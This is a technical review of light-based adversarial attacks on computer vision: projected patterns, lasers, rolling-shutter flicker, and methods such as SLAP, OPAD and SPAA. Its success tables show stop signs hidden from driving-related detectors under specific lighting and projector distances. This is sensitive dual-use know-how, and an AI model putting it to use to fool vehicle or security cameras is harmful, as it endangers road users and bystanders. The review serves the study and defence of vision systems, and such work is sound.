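# Light-based physical attacks on computer vision: lasers, projectors, and the trade-off between stealth and robustness

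## How a camera turns light into a label, and where an attacker can intervene

Light-based attacks on computer vision try to make an image-recognition system err by shining light on an object or into a camera. Computer vision software, now almost always a neural network trained on labelled pictures, identifies what camera images contain, such as a stop sign, a pedestrian or a particular face. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and face-recognition gates depend on it. Since about 2013 researchers have known that small, calculated changes to an image can make such a network give a wrong answer. They first altered stored image files, then real objects, mostly with printed stickers, and later turned to projectors, lasers and flickering lamps. Light-based attacks are still less studied than printed ones. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues,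 2022; January 2026 version) sorts 39 papers by the physical form of the attack: 21 used patches (printed patterns placed on or near an object), 10 used optical means and 8 used 3D-printed objects.

A lamp leaves nothing on the object and can be switched off instantly, but its light has to show up against sunlight and every other lamp nearby. An attacker wants the attack to be both stealthy (hard to notice) and robust (still effective when the lighting, distance, angle, camera or model changes). How compatible these goals are depends largely on how cameras work.

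### From lamp to surface

Lumens measure the total visible light that a source gives off. Lux measures how much of that light lands on each square metre of a surface, so one lux is one lumen per square metre. A 2,000-lumen office projector therefore delivers 2,000 lux if its beam covers one square metre, but only 500 lux if the beam covers four.

A dim living room has about 50 lux. *Illuminance Levels*, from Czech Technical University in Prague, lists a recommended 300 to 750 lux for offices. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020), a study of projector attacks, gives roughly 400 lux for a clear sunset, 40 for an overcast sunset and 18,000 for a sunny day. Direct sun can reach 100,000 lux. The projector in the example provides four times the light of a 500-lux office but only a ninth of the light of an 18,000-lux sunny day, which is why projected patterns fade outdoors.

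The surface then reflects part of the light. Red paint reflects most of the red light that reaches it and absorbs most of the blue, so a blue beam on a red sign returns weakly. The light leaving each point of the surface equals that point's reflectance multiplied by the sum of the ambient light (all the light that the attacker does not control) and the attacker's light. The attacker can only add to that sum, so a lamp cannot darken a white letter as a black sticker can.

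### Lens, exposure and colour

A lens focuses the returning light onto the sensor, a grid of photodiodes that convert light into electric charge. Each photodiode collects charge for a set exposure time, and a longer exposure gives a brighter image. Most cameras set this time automatically. The webcam that Lovisotto and colleagues used to calibrate their projections set it to 33 milliseconds at 120 lux and 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. With automatic exposure, the attacker's share of the total light matters more than its absolute amount. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) point out in *They See Me Rollin'* that blinding a camera with a very strong beam also forces a large, sudden change in exposure, which simple monitoring can catch.

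Photodiodes register only the intensity of light, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a mosaic of tiny colour filters, usually in the Bayer pattern, where rows of red and green filters alternate with rows of green and blue. Software reconstructs full colour from neighbouring pixels and then applies white balance, a correction for the tint of the lighting. Coloured light can disrupt both steps. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rolling Colors* that a red laser raised a camera's red channel far more than the other two, and that interference on one part of the frame could make white balance miscolour the rest.

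Silicon photodiodes also respond to near-infrared, light just beyond visible red that people cannot see. Their sensitivity differs enough from the eye's that NIST, the US standards institute, puts a correction filter in front of the silicon photodiode in its standard light meters. Colour cameras commonly have a filter that blocks infrared, but many night-vision cameras omit it or move it aside after dark. Whether an infrared lamp can affect a camera depends mainly on that filter. Lux readings cannot be used to predict the effect, because lux weights light by the eye's sensitivity and so excludes infrared.

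### The timing of a rolling shutter

Some sensors have a global shutter, which exposes every row of the image at once but requires extra memory on the chip and costs more. Most cheap sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows one after another. Yan and colleagues reported in 2022 that most vehicle cameras had rolling shutters, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, say that Tesla and Baidu's Apollo driving platform use them.

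If each row starts a time $t_r$ after the one above it and collects light for a time $t_e$, then row $y$ collects light from $(y-1)t_r$ until $(y-1)t_r + t_e$, counted from the start of the frame. A frame of $N$ rows takes $N t_r + t_e$. For example, a camera with 1,000 rows, a row delay of 20 microseconds and an exposure time of 1 millisecond takes 21 milliseconds to capture a frame. A flash of 0.2 milliseconds reaches only the roughly 60 rows that are collecting light while it lasts, and leaves a stripe covering about 6% of the picture's height.

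Now lengthen the exposure to 10 milliseconds. The same flash touches about 510 rows, but it fills only a fiftieth of each row's exposure, where before it filled up to a fifth. The stripe becomes wide and faint. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, express this in a formula for the brightness of the pixel at column $x$ and row $y$:

$$i(x,y) = I_{amb}(x,y) + I_{sig}(x,y)\,g(y), \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{t_e}\int_0^{t_e} f(t_y+s)\,ds$$

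Here $I_{amb}$ is the image under ambient light alone, $I_{sig}$ is the image under the attacker's lamp alone at full strength, $f$ is the lamp's brightness over time on a scale from 0 to 1, $t_y$ is the moment row $y$ opens, and $s$ is the time since then. The flicker affects the image only through $g(y)$, the average of $f$ over one row's exposure. A flickering lamp can therefore produce only stripes that run along the rows. Bright surroundings shorten the exposure, which helps the attacker by sharpening the stripes, but they also dilute the attacker's light.

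Ordinary lighting can cause the effect without an attacker. Many dimmable LED lamps work by switching on and off very quickly, and Köhler and colleagues note that they often leave bright horizontal bars in indoor footage.

### From image to label

The finished image goes to one or more neural networks. A classifier takes a picture of one thing and gives a probability for each of its classes. A detector takes a whole scene and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the system discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. Driving software often uses the two in sequence. In Apollo, as Yan and colleagues describe it, a detector finds the traffic lights and a second network classifies each one as red, yellow, green or black, with black also covering uncertain cases.

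To make a red light register as green, the interference must change the classifier's label without hiding the light from the detector. If the detector finds nothing, the classifier has nothing to label, and a car with a good map may notice that a traffic light is missing. A single wrong frame in a video is also unlikely to matter much. Guo and colleagues therefore require an attack to produce the same wrong label over many consecutive frames, and they call such an attack stable.

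An attacker can add light at two places in this chain, the object and the camera. Light on the object is subject to everything described above. The paint filters it, ambient light dilutes it, and any camera or bystander with a view of the object receives it too. Light sent into the lens skips the surface and reaches one camera. The attacker has to keep it on that camera if the camera moves, but can use it to mark parts of the picture that show objects the attacker has no access to. Attacks that don't use light can also target either the object or the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera, so the attacker need not touch any object in the scene.

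### What counts as an attack, and as a success

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions: the model is right before the change, the model is wrong after it, and a person is right both times. By this standard, flooding a camera with light until the picture is white does not produce an adversarial example, because a person could not read the picture either.

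A model $f$ receives an image $x$, and the attacker adds a disturbance $\delta$. An untargeted attack needs only some wrong answer, $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. A targeted attack needs $f(x+\delta) = t$, where $t$ is a label chosen in advance, and is usually harder. In digital attacks, researchers keep $\delta$ small by a numerical measure. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists three common measures: the number of altered pixels, the overall (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images, and the largest change to any pixel.

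Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's structure and internal weights, and can calculate which change to the input would raise the probability of a wrong answer fastest. A black-box attacker cannot see the internals, but the term covers very different situations. For Guo and colleagues, a black-box attacker has a copy of the model and can run it at will, while Köhler and colleagues assume an attacker who gets no feedback from the target camera.

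The attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the model errs as the attacker wants. It depends on whether any error counts or only the targeted one, and on how the study treats images that the model would have got wrong anyway. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, count only camera positions from which the model recognised the unaltered object. Lovisotto and colleagues instead count all frames in which the model misses the sign, and report separately how often it misses a sign with no projection on it. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

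### The stop-sign stickers

Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which Eykholt and colleagues presented at a conference in 2018, is the most natural printed attack to compare with light-based ones. It places a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The algorithm first computes a disturbance over the whole sign to find where the classifier is most sensitive. It then restricts the disturbance to sticker-shaped regions in those areas and penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The method assumes white-box access to the classifier.

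The main target was LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, trained on 17 kinds of US road sign and 91% accurate on its test set. It labeled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" in photographs from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away. The margin was sometimes small. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the network scored the false label 0.37 and the true one 0.31. In video from a car approaching at no more than 20 miles per hour, it labeled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of sampled frames, and it read the clean sign correctly in every sampled frame. Against a second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, the attack succeeded from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of video frames.

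These results are strong, but the targets were easy to attack. The researchers cropped each image around the sign by hand, and when they cropped less carefully, the average targeted success rate fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. Both networks were classifiers, and *Adversarial camera stickers* cites a test in which the stickers did not fool the detectors of the time, although Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector. The researchers also did not control the lighting, so the experiment does not show how well the stickers work at a given lux level.

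### Expectation over transformation

A disturbance calculated for one photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))\big] \; - \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

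The original is $x$ and the altered version is $x'$. Each $t$ is a possible real-world change to the picture, such as a rotation, dimmer light or camera noise, and $T$ is the distribution from which the attacker draws these changes. The first term rewards a high probability $P$ for the target label $y^{*}$, averaged over the draws. The second penalises visible difference $d$ from the original, weighted by $\lambda$. The computer draws a batch of random views, works out how a small change to the pattern would affect the average, makes that change and repeats with new draws.

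Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, then a standard image classifier, using 100 photographs of each 3D-printed object. The network labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs. It labelled a baseball as an espresso, the target label, in 59 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 31. The success rate for the baseball is therefore 59% if only the target label counts, or 90% if any wrong label does.

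How well the method works depends on which changes it averages over. Athalye and colleagues used simulated changes, whereas RP2 adds photographs of real signs in varied conditions, because simulation can miss physical effects. A pattern that must work in a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger visible change, so making an attack more robust tends to make it less stealthy.

### Three meanings of stealth

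The word "stealthy" has at least three meanings in this literature, and an attack can qualify under one while failing the others.

The oldest form of stealth is to keep the visible change small. In a digital attack, the change can be too slight for anyone to notice, but a camera tends to lose such fine detail, so physical attacks use more noticeable changes. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets the standard as "perceptible but not conspicuous". The RP2 stickers are plainly visible and escape suspicion only if passers-by take them for graffiti.

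A second meaning is a change that the eye cannot see, however large it is for the camera. Infrared light and fast flicker both qualify. Guo and colleagues put the limit of human flicker perception at 50 to 90 cycles per second, above which a lamp appears steady. Sayles and colleagues set no limit on the size of their disturbance because the eye cannot see it. A person at the scene notices only a lit object, but anyone watching the recording can see the stripes.

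The third kind of stealth is brevity. Lovisotto and colleagues project patterns that are in plain view while they last, but the attacker can switch them on for one chosen vehicle and leave no trace afterwards. A sticker stays up for every passing car and for anyone who inspects the sign. Software may notice what people miss, or the reverse, so calling an attack stealthy means little without specifying the observer, whether a driver, a pedestrian, someone reviewing footage or an automatic monitor.

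## Adding projected light to a surface

A projector can send a different colour to each part of a surface, which gives an attacker much finer control than an ordinary lamp. Lovisotto and colleagues presented the best-known projector attack on road signs, SLAP (Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations), at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. In a dimly lit hall, SLAP made four neural networks miss a real stop sign in almost every video frame. In light slightly brighter than an office's, it lost most of its effect on three of the four, mainly because of how projected light combines with the paint and the existing light on the sign.

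### Why a projector cannot darken a surface

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, describe what a camera records at one point of a lit surface as

$$g = V\,\mathcal{M}(f) + b$$

Here $f$ holds the red, green and blue values that the computer sends to the projector for that point, each between 0 and 1. $\mathcal{M}$ is the projector's response curve, which is needed because doubling a value does not double the light. The $3 \times 3$ matrix $V$ gives the amount of each projected colour that reaches each of the camera's colour channels after reflection, and $b$ is what the camera records from ambient light alone. Because $f$ cannot go below zero, $g$ cannot go below $b$ as long as the camera's settings stay the same. In practice the minimum is slightly higher than $b$, because projectors send some dim light even to the black parts of a picture (Baird, 2015,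 *How do projectors project the color black?*).

An attacker can partly get around this limit by making everything else brighter. Gnanasambandam and colleagues light the whole object with an even grey and vary the pattern above and below that level. Points that receive less light than the grey look dark next to their neighbours, and a camera that has shortened its exposure time for the brighter scene records them as darker than before the projection. This works well only when the projector is much stronger than the ambient light.

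An attacker has to block light to darken a surface outright. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) reports a daytime test in which a piece of cardboard cast a shadow on a US 25-mph sign, and a classifier misread the sign in every frame of the video. Bright sun weakens a projector attack but helps this one, because a shadow works by removing ambient light.

### Red paint under coloured light

A stop sign is mostly red, and red paint reflects little light. The US Federal Highway Administration (2024) sets limits on the daytime luminance factor of each road sign colour. This factor is the material's brightness as a percentage of a perfect white surface's brightness in the same light. For most types of reflective sheeting, white must be at least 27% or 40%, depending on the type, while red must be between 2.5% and 15%. Lovisotto and colleagues tested their sign in England, so the US limits are only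 a rough guide to it.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows the effect on colour. Suppose the sign's paint reflects 50% of red light and 5% of green and blue, and white ambient light has a strength of 1 in each channel. The camera receives 0.50 red, 0.05 green and 0.05 blue. If a projector adds blue light at 6.7 times the ambient level (800 projected lux to 120 ambient lux), the blue value rises to 0.38 and the sign looks purple. At 600 ambient lux, the same projector adds only 1.3 times the ambient level, so blue reaches 0.12 and the sign still looks red.

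The same blue light changes white lettering far more. If the lettering reflects 80% of every colour, its blue value rises from 0.8 to about 6.1 in the dim room and to about 1.9 in the brighter one. In measurements by Lovisotto and colleagues, the white parts of the sign took on blue tones, while the red parts mostly changed from one shade of red to another. A sticker, by contrast, covers the paint, so it can be black or white whatever colour is underneath.

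Road signs also have retroreflective sheeting, which sends much of a headlight's beam back towards the car (Federal Highway Administration, *Daytime Color Appearance of Retroreflective Traffic Control Sign Materials*, 2013). The sheeting would also send part of a projector's light back towards the projector and away from a camera elsewhere. Lovisotto and colleagues nevertheless found traffic signs easier to attack than other objects, and attribute this to how strongly the material reflects.

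The surface can matter more than the choice of network. Gnanasambandam and colleagues made 16 attempts on each of four objects, each time aiming for a particular wrong label. They succeeded 16 times with a cardigan, 8 with a basketball, 4 with a mug and 3 with a teddy bear. Results differed much less between the two classifiers, with 17 of 32 attempts succeeding against VGG-16 (2014) and 14 of 32 against ResNet-50 (2015). They attribute the failures to optics. Shiny objects reflect glare that the projector cannot recolour, and on a bright red shirt the camera's red channel is already close to its maximum.

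### How SLAP computes a pattern

SLAP begins by measuring which colours the projector can produce on the sign. The researchers filmed the sign without projection and then under 27 plain colours, made by combining three levels each of red, green and blue. They took the median of ten frames for each colour to suppress sensor noise. They left a short gap with no projection between colours because the camera needed a few frames to settle after each change.

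This gave them triples of colours: the original colour of a patch of the sign, the colour projected onto it and the colour the camera recorded. They fitted a small neural network to predict the third colour from the first two, with an error of less than 1% per colour channel. The network replaces the matrix and response curve in the equation above. In *Setup-Independent Full Projector Compensation*, a study of how to correct projected images on uneven or patterned surfaces, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain that a matrix alone is often too simple because projectors and cameras respond nonlinearly to light, and the surface, the ambient light and the camera's exposure jointly affect the captured picture. SLAP's colour model therefore holds for one surface in one kind of light. Other work produced models that cover whole scenes.

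The next step is to find the pattern. Because the colour model is itself a neural network, the computer can trace how a small change in the projected image would alter the camera's picture, and how that would alter the output of the network under attack. It adjusts the projected image $w$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,m}\big[J(f(t + m\cdot P(x,w)))\big] + \lambda\,\lVert P(x,w)-x\rVert_p + \mathrm{TV}(w)$$

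In this formula, $x$ is the picture of the unaltered sign and $P(x,w)$ is the colour model's prediction of the sign with the pattern on it. The transformation $m$ tilts, turns and resizes the sign, and $t$ is a road scene that the computer pastes it into. The network under attack is $f$. For a classifier, $J$ is the probability of "stop sign", and for a detector it is the sum of that probability over all the boxes. The first term is a form of expectation over transformation. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible change to the sign. The third, total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring parts of the pattern, which a camera would blur.

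The simulated views covered tilts of up to 30 degrees, small changes in brightness, and sign sizes from 25 to 90 pixels. The pattern was a coarse grid of 25 by 25 coloured cells, so that it would still register when the sign was far away.

### The contrast ratio

A simple ratio captures much of the effect of ambient light. If $A$ is the ambient light on the sign and $P$ is the projected light, both in lux, the brightest possible point is brighter than an unlit point of the same paint by a factor of

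$$C = \frac{A+P}{A}$$

The paint's reflectance cancels out. Lovisotto and colleagues measured about 800 lux of white projector light at the sign. In 120 lux of ambient light, $C$ is 920/120, or about 7.7. In 600 lux it is about 2.3. On a sunny day, with 18,000 lux, it is 1.04, so even the projector's full white would brighten the sign by only 4%. Reaching a ratio of 7.7 in that light would take 120,000 lux from the projector, more than direct sunlight provides.

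Stickers do not lose contrast in this way. White paint that reflects 80% of the light is 16 times as bright as a black sticker that reflects 5%, both in a dim room and in full sun.

The ratio is an illustration and cannot predict whether an attack will succeed. It leaves out the camera's exposure, the surface's colour and the network's sensitivity, and it uses the projector's full white, although most patterns use dimmer colours. Still, projected pictures are commonly judged in a similar way. AVIXA's *Image System Contrast Ratio*, an audiovisual industry standard, also counts room lighting as part of the system. An earlier draft standard, quoted in *Contrast and Brightness*, proposed a ratio of 7 for basic viewing of information.

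The same ratio affects how easily people at the scene can see the pattern. Dusk gives the attacker the best contrast in the camera, but it also makes the pattern easiest for a passer-by to see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) call the illumination that projector attacks need "far from being stealthy". SLAP's stealth therefore depends on projecting the pattern only briefly. Infrared light is invisible to people, but Zimmer and colleagues estimate that an infrared lamp of fixed power also has less effect on the camera's picture as ambient light increases.

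### Indoor results

Lovisotto and colleagues ran their main tests in a lecture theatre, with the projector two metres from a stop sign 60 centimetres across. They set the ambient light to five levels from 120 to 600 lux and computed new patterns for each. They filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side, using a phone camera instead of the webcam used to fit the colour model.

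They tested four networks, all now old: the detectors YOLOv3 (2018) and Mask R-CNN (2017), and the sign classifiers Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN, which Eykholt and colleagues had attacked with stickers. The attack was untargeted, and its success rate is the share of frames in which the network did not recognize a stop sign. Each figure below is for a pattern computed with full access to the network it was tested on.

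| Ambient light (lux) | Contrast ratio | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 7.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| 180 | 5.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 90.53% | 99.95% |
| 300 | 3.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 56.51% | 99.81% |
| 440 | 2.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 56.34% | 98.44% |
| 600 | 2.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 12.79% | 69.05% |

The classifier figures come from the same study's defence trials. Its transfer tests give lower rates for the same two networks (7.2% for Gtsrb-CNN and 57.5% for Lisa-CNN at 600 lux), but the overall decline is similar.

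At 300 lux and the same contrast ratio, the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 96.5% of frames but from Mask R-CNN in only 14%. They noticed that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, or even from a faint reflection in a window. Projecting light onto the face of a sign does not change its outline. Mask R-CNN was much slower, though, at about 300 milliseconds per image against 22 for YOLOv3, a drawback for driving at the time.

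Bright light weakened the attack even in simulation. For Gtsrb-CNN, the final optimisation loss rose from 0.01 at 120 lux to 9.12 at 600 lux. So few colours were available in bright light that the optimisation could not find a pattern that worked well. Better alignment or a sharper lens would not have solved this problem.

It is less clear how much of the success was due to the patterns themselves, since any added light might disturb a network. *Projecting Trouble* (2018), an early projector study, checked this by also testing plain white light and a randomly placed coloured square. Lovisotto and colleagues compared their patterns with an unlit sign, but they also tested each network on patterns made for the others, which offers a partial check. At 120 lux, Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign in 99.9% of frames under its own pattern but never under patterns made for the two detectors, so extra light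 alone was evidently not enough.

The evidence is weaker at 440 lux. In the transfer tests, Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign in 43.7% of frames with its own pattern, but also in 40.3% with YOLOv3's pattern and 41.1% with Mask R-CNN's. Something other than the tailored pattern probably caused many of these errors, possibly the floodlight that the researchers pointed at the sign to reach the higher light levels. They reported indoor figures for the sign without projection only at 180 lux, so the floodlight's effect is unknown. Gtsrb-CNN's rate in the table, which stays near 56% from 300 to 440 lux, may therefore overstate how well the attack held up. Lisa-CNN's result at 440 lux is more convincing, because its own pattern succeeded in 97.4% of frames and the other three in 36% to 41%.

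### The drive near sunset

The researchers also tested SLAP on a private road in Oxford, shortly before sunset in early October. The sign stood two metres high, with the projector again about two metres from it, and received about 120 lux of ambient light. A car approached at 10 to 15 kilometres per hour with its headlights on, while a phone inside filmed the sign from 18 metres away until it left the frame at about 7 metres. The researchers used the patterns they had computed indoors for 120 lux.

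Both classifiers missed the sign in all frames, and both detectors missed it in more than 77%. The patterns still worked in a new location, with a moving camera and under ordinary headlights, whose light was negligible compared with the projector's. The researchers expect high beams to weaken the attack.

The test is weaker evidence about a complete vehicle, because the networks processed recorded video and did not control the car. No map or braking system was involved that might have compensated for a missed sign. The speed was also low, and 120 lux was the light level most favourable to the attack among those tested indoors. An appendix to the preprint plots further drives at 190, 280 and 450 lux. For daytime use, Lovisotto and colleagues limit the attack to dark overcast days and the hours near sunrise or sunset, when ambient light is below about 400 lux.

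### Distance and beam spread

A projector's beam widens as it travels. At twice the distance, the picture is twice as wide and twice as high, so the light covers four times the area and the lux falls to a quarter. With the lens unchanged, a projector that delivers 800 lux at 2 metres delivers 200 at 4 metres and 50 at 8. In 120 lux of ambient light, the contrast ratio would drop from 7.7 to 2.7 and then to 1.4. Light that arrives at an angle also spreads over more of the surface. At 60 degrees from head-on, the lux is halved.

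Moving the camera away from the sign makes the sign smaller in the picture but does not change the balance of projected and ambient light on it. This helps to explain why SLAP worked in dim light with the camera 1 to 12 metres from the sign and the projector close to it.

A projector with a narrower beam can be placed further from the sign. Even at two metres, much of the beam in the experiment was wasted. The researchers measured a total output of about 2,200 lumens, enough to light 2.75 square metres at 800 lux, but the face of the sign is only about 0.3 square metres. They calculated that a projector with a narrower beam could deliver 800 lux from 7.5 metres, and one costing about 14 times as much could deliver it from 13 metres. Both estimates assume 120 lux of ambient light, and the researchers did not test the attack at either distance.

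### Transfer to other models

An attacker who cannot inspect a car's network could compute a pattern on a different network and hope it also works on the car's. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this by running each set of videos through the other networks and through Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service.

Patterns transferred well between the two detectors only in dim light. At 120 lux, the pattern made for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames, and the pattern made for YOLOv3 hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73.4%. At 300 lux the rates were 32.0% and 3.6%, and at 600 lux both were below 1%. Patterns made for the more complex network generally transferred better, perhaps because they had to disrupt features that simpler networks also use.

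Google Vision also missed the sign less often in brighter light. At 120 lux, it missed the sign in every tested frame with the patterns made for either detector, and in 72.4% and 77.1% of frames with those made for Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 15.8% to 23.7% of frames, depending on the pattern. The researchers tested only one frame per second and left out frames from more than six metres away, because the service missed most signs at that range even without an attack. Some of the misses at closer range may also have been ordinary errors.

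The two classifiers did not follow this trend. YOLOv3's pattern caused no errors in Gtsrb-CNN at 120 lux but made it miss the sign in 32.5% of frames at 600 lux. A weaker projection is unlikely to transfer better, so the lighting may have caused these errors too.

All four of SLAP's targets are convolutional networks, and most later light-based attacks have also targeted this family. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) points out that few have targeted modern models that process both images and text. SLAP's transfer rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems. More recent projector attacks include transfer in the optimisation, and *VIPA* (2026) presents a method designed to work across viewpoints and classifiers.

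## Fitting a projected pattern to a scene, a viewpoint and a model

A camera's picture of the lit object always differs from the picture sent to the projector, so a pattern that fools a classifier on the computer can fail once projected. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers published four methods that predict the camera's picture and use the prediction to choose a pattern. The later methods are also meant to make a single pattern work on several classifiers and from many viewpoints. Experiments with these methods include the most direct measurements of how success falls as a pattern becomes fainter.

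### Why the photographed pattern differs from the one sent

Part of the difference comes from geometry, because the projector and camera are in different places. A square in the projected picture may look skewed on a box and broken up on a teddy bear, and the projector's light doesn't reach some parts of the object that the camera can see. The surface's materials and the response curves of the projector and camera also change the colours. SLAP avoided most of the geometric problems by attacking a flat sign.

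Cameras also add noise. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), Biton, Shams and colleagues photographed unchanged laboratory scenes every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels changed from one photograph to the next. A pattern that shifts colours only slightly has to stand out from this variation.

In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues attacked a network that estimates the distance to every point in a single photograph. They tested the attack in a miniature room at one-twelfth scale. A pattern designed in a simulator made half of a locker vanish from the simulated depth map, but it had much less effect when they physically projected it.

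They then stopped using the simulator. The computer projected each candidate pattern, photographed the result and used the best candidates to generate new ones. This worked in the real model room, and a longer run also worked against Depth Anything V2 (2024), a much newer network. However, the first search took about 25,000 projections (31 candidates in each of 800 rounds), and the final patterns were plainly visible.

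Biton and colleagues also improved patterns by projecting and photographing them, and tried this outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. An attacker who works this way has to light up the target many times before the attack, which undermines the stealth of a brief projection. The four methods below need far fewer trial projections because they first build a model of the scene.

### The objective and its limit on visible change

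All four methods address nearly the same problem. Let $x$ be the picture sent to the projector, $\pi(x)$ the photograph that results and $x_0$ a plain grey picture. A targeted attack has to solve

$$\max_{x}\; P\big(t \mid \pi(x)\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad D\big(\pi(x),\pi(x_0)\big)<\varepsilon \;\;\text{and}\;\; 0\le x\le 1$$

Here $P$ is the classifier's probability for the chosen wrong label $t$, $D$ measures the difference between the photographs with and without the pattern, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on visible change. The last condition restricts $x$ to values the projector can produce. An untargeted attack instead lowers the probability of the correct label.

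$D$ compares the pattern with plain grey projector light, not with the projector off. The stealth figures in these studies therefore describe how much the pattern changes a camera's picture of an object that a projector is already lighting. They leave out the grey light itself, which people at the scene can see, so a passer-by might still notice the projector.

### OPAD: an equation for the optics

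OPAD (optical adversarial attack), a 2021 method by Gnanasambandam and colleagues, uses the equation from the previous section, $g = V\mathcal{M}(f) + b$, with a separate colour matrix $V$ for every pixel. Six photographs of the scene, each under a different projected picture, are enough to estimate the unknowns.

The computer then runs an ordinary digital attack on the camera's picture in small steps. After each one, it inverts the equation to find what the projector would have to send, clips any values outside the projector's range, and applies the equation again to calculate how much of the change remains.

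In a test on a book, OPAD's model of the optics made the attack succeed more often. The researchers tried to make VGG-16 give the book 15 different wrong labels, and OPAD succeeded with 10. The same attack succeeded with only 3 when it used a single colour correction for the whole scene, as an earlier study of face recognition had done.

"Optical Adversarial Attack" concludes that OPAD cannot go unnoticed. A digital attack only has to change the image enough to switch the classifier's label, while a projected attack must also compensate for losses in the optics. The strength needed also depends on the target label. Making the classifier label the book a "comic book" took a weaker pattern than making it answer "pretzel", but both patterns were visible.

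OPAD also tolerated some changes to the camera. With the pattern projected on a metal stop sign, GTSRB-CNN still classified the sign as a speed limit of 60 after the camera moved by 30 degrees. A pattern computed at a sensor sensitivity of ISO 800 worked from ISO 200 to 1600 but failed at ISO 3200, where many pixels reached their maximum value. The attack also failed when the camera zoomed out too far. These were single demonstrations, so they give no success rates.

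### SPAA: a learned model and alternating steps

Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, replaced the equation with a neural network called PCNet (Project-and-Capture Network). PCNet takes the image to be projected, a photograph of the scene under grey light, and a mask of the areas the projector lights directly. One part of the network learns where each projector pixel lands in the camera's image, and another learns how the colours change. They trained PCNet separately for each scene on 500 pairs of projected and photographed images, which took three minutes to collect.

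The computer adjusts the pattern through PCNet much as SLAP does through its colour model. It still has to balance the error against the visible change. Huang and Ling tried adding the two aims together in one weighted score, but alternating between them worked better. In each round, the computer predicts the photograph and then takes one of two steps:

- If the target label's probability is below 90%, or the visible change is below a set minimum, it adjusts the pattern to raise that probability.
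- Otherwise, it adjusts the pattern to reduce the visible change.

At the end, it keeps the successful pattern with the smallest visible change.

The formula above sets a maximum to keep the pattern faint, but the attack also needs a minimum because PCNet's predictions are imperfect. A pattern that barely works in simulation is likely to fail on the real object. On 200 test pictures per scene, PCNet's average error was 10.5 on a scale of pixel differences, while the attack patterns changed the photographs by only 6.4 to 11.5 on that scale. The test pictures were colourful and textured, so the error for faint patterns is probably smaller, but the attack still needs a safety margin.

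### Success rates for fainter patterns

Huang and Ling tested SPAA on 13 scenes with various objects, about 1.5 metres from the projector and camera. The classifiers were VGG-16 (2014), ResNet-18 (2015) and Inception v3 (2015). For each scene and classifier, they made ten targeted attempts and one untargeted attempt, with the camera in the same position as during training. Each row below therefore covers 390 targeted and 39 untargeted attempts.

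The table gives averages from the supplement by Huang and Ling. Its second column shows ΔE, a measure of colour difference designed to match human vision. As a rule of thumb, a ΔE of about 1 is the smallest difference people can see between two colours side by side.

| Minimum change (setting) | Measured ΔE | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.70 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| 7 | 3.31 | 81.0% | 100% |
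| 9 | 4.00 | 87.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 4.65 | 89.7% | 100% |

Dimming the projected pattern reduces targeted success more when the pattern is already faint. Lowering ΔE from 4.65 to 4.00 reduces targeted success by less than 3 percentage points, while lowering it from 3.31 to 2.70 reduces it by about 20 points. Untargeted success hardly changes, because any wrong label counts. Targeted success also varies by classifier. At the faintest setting, it was 73.1% against ResNet-18 but only 41.5% against Inception v3.

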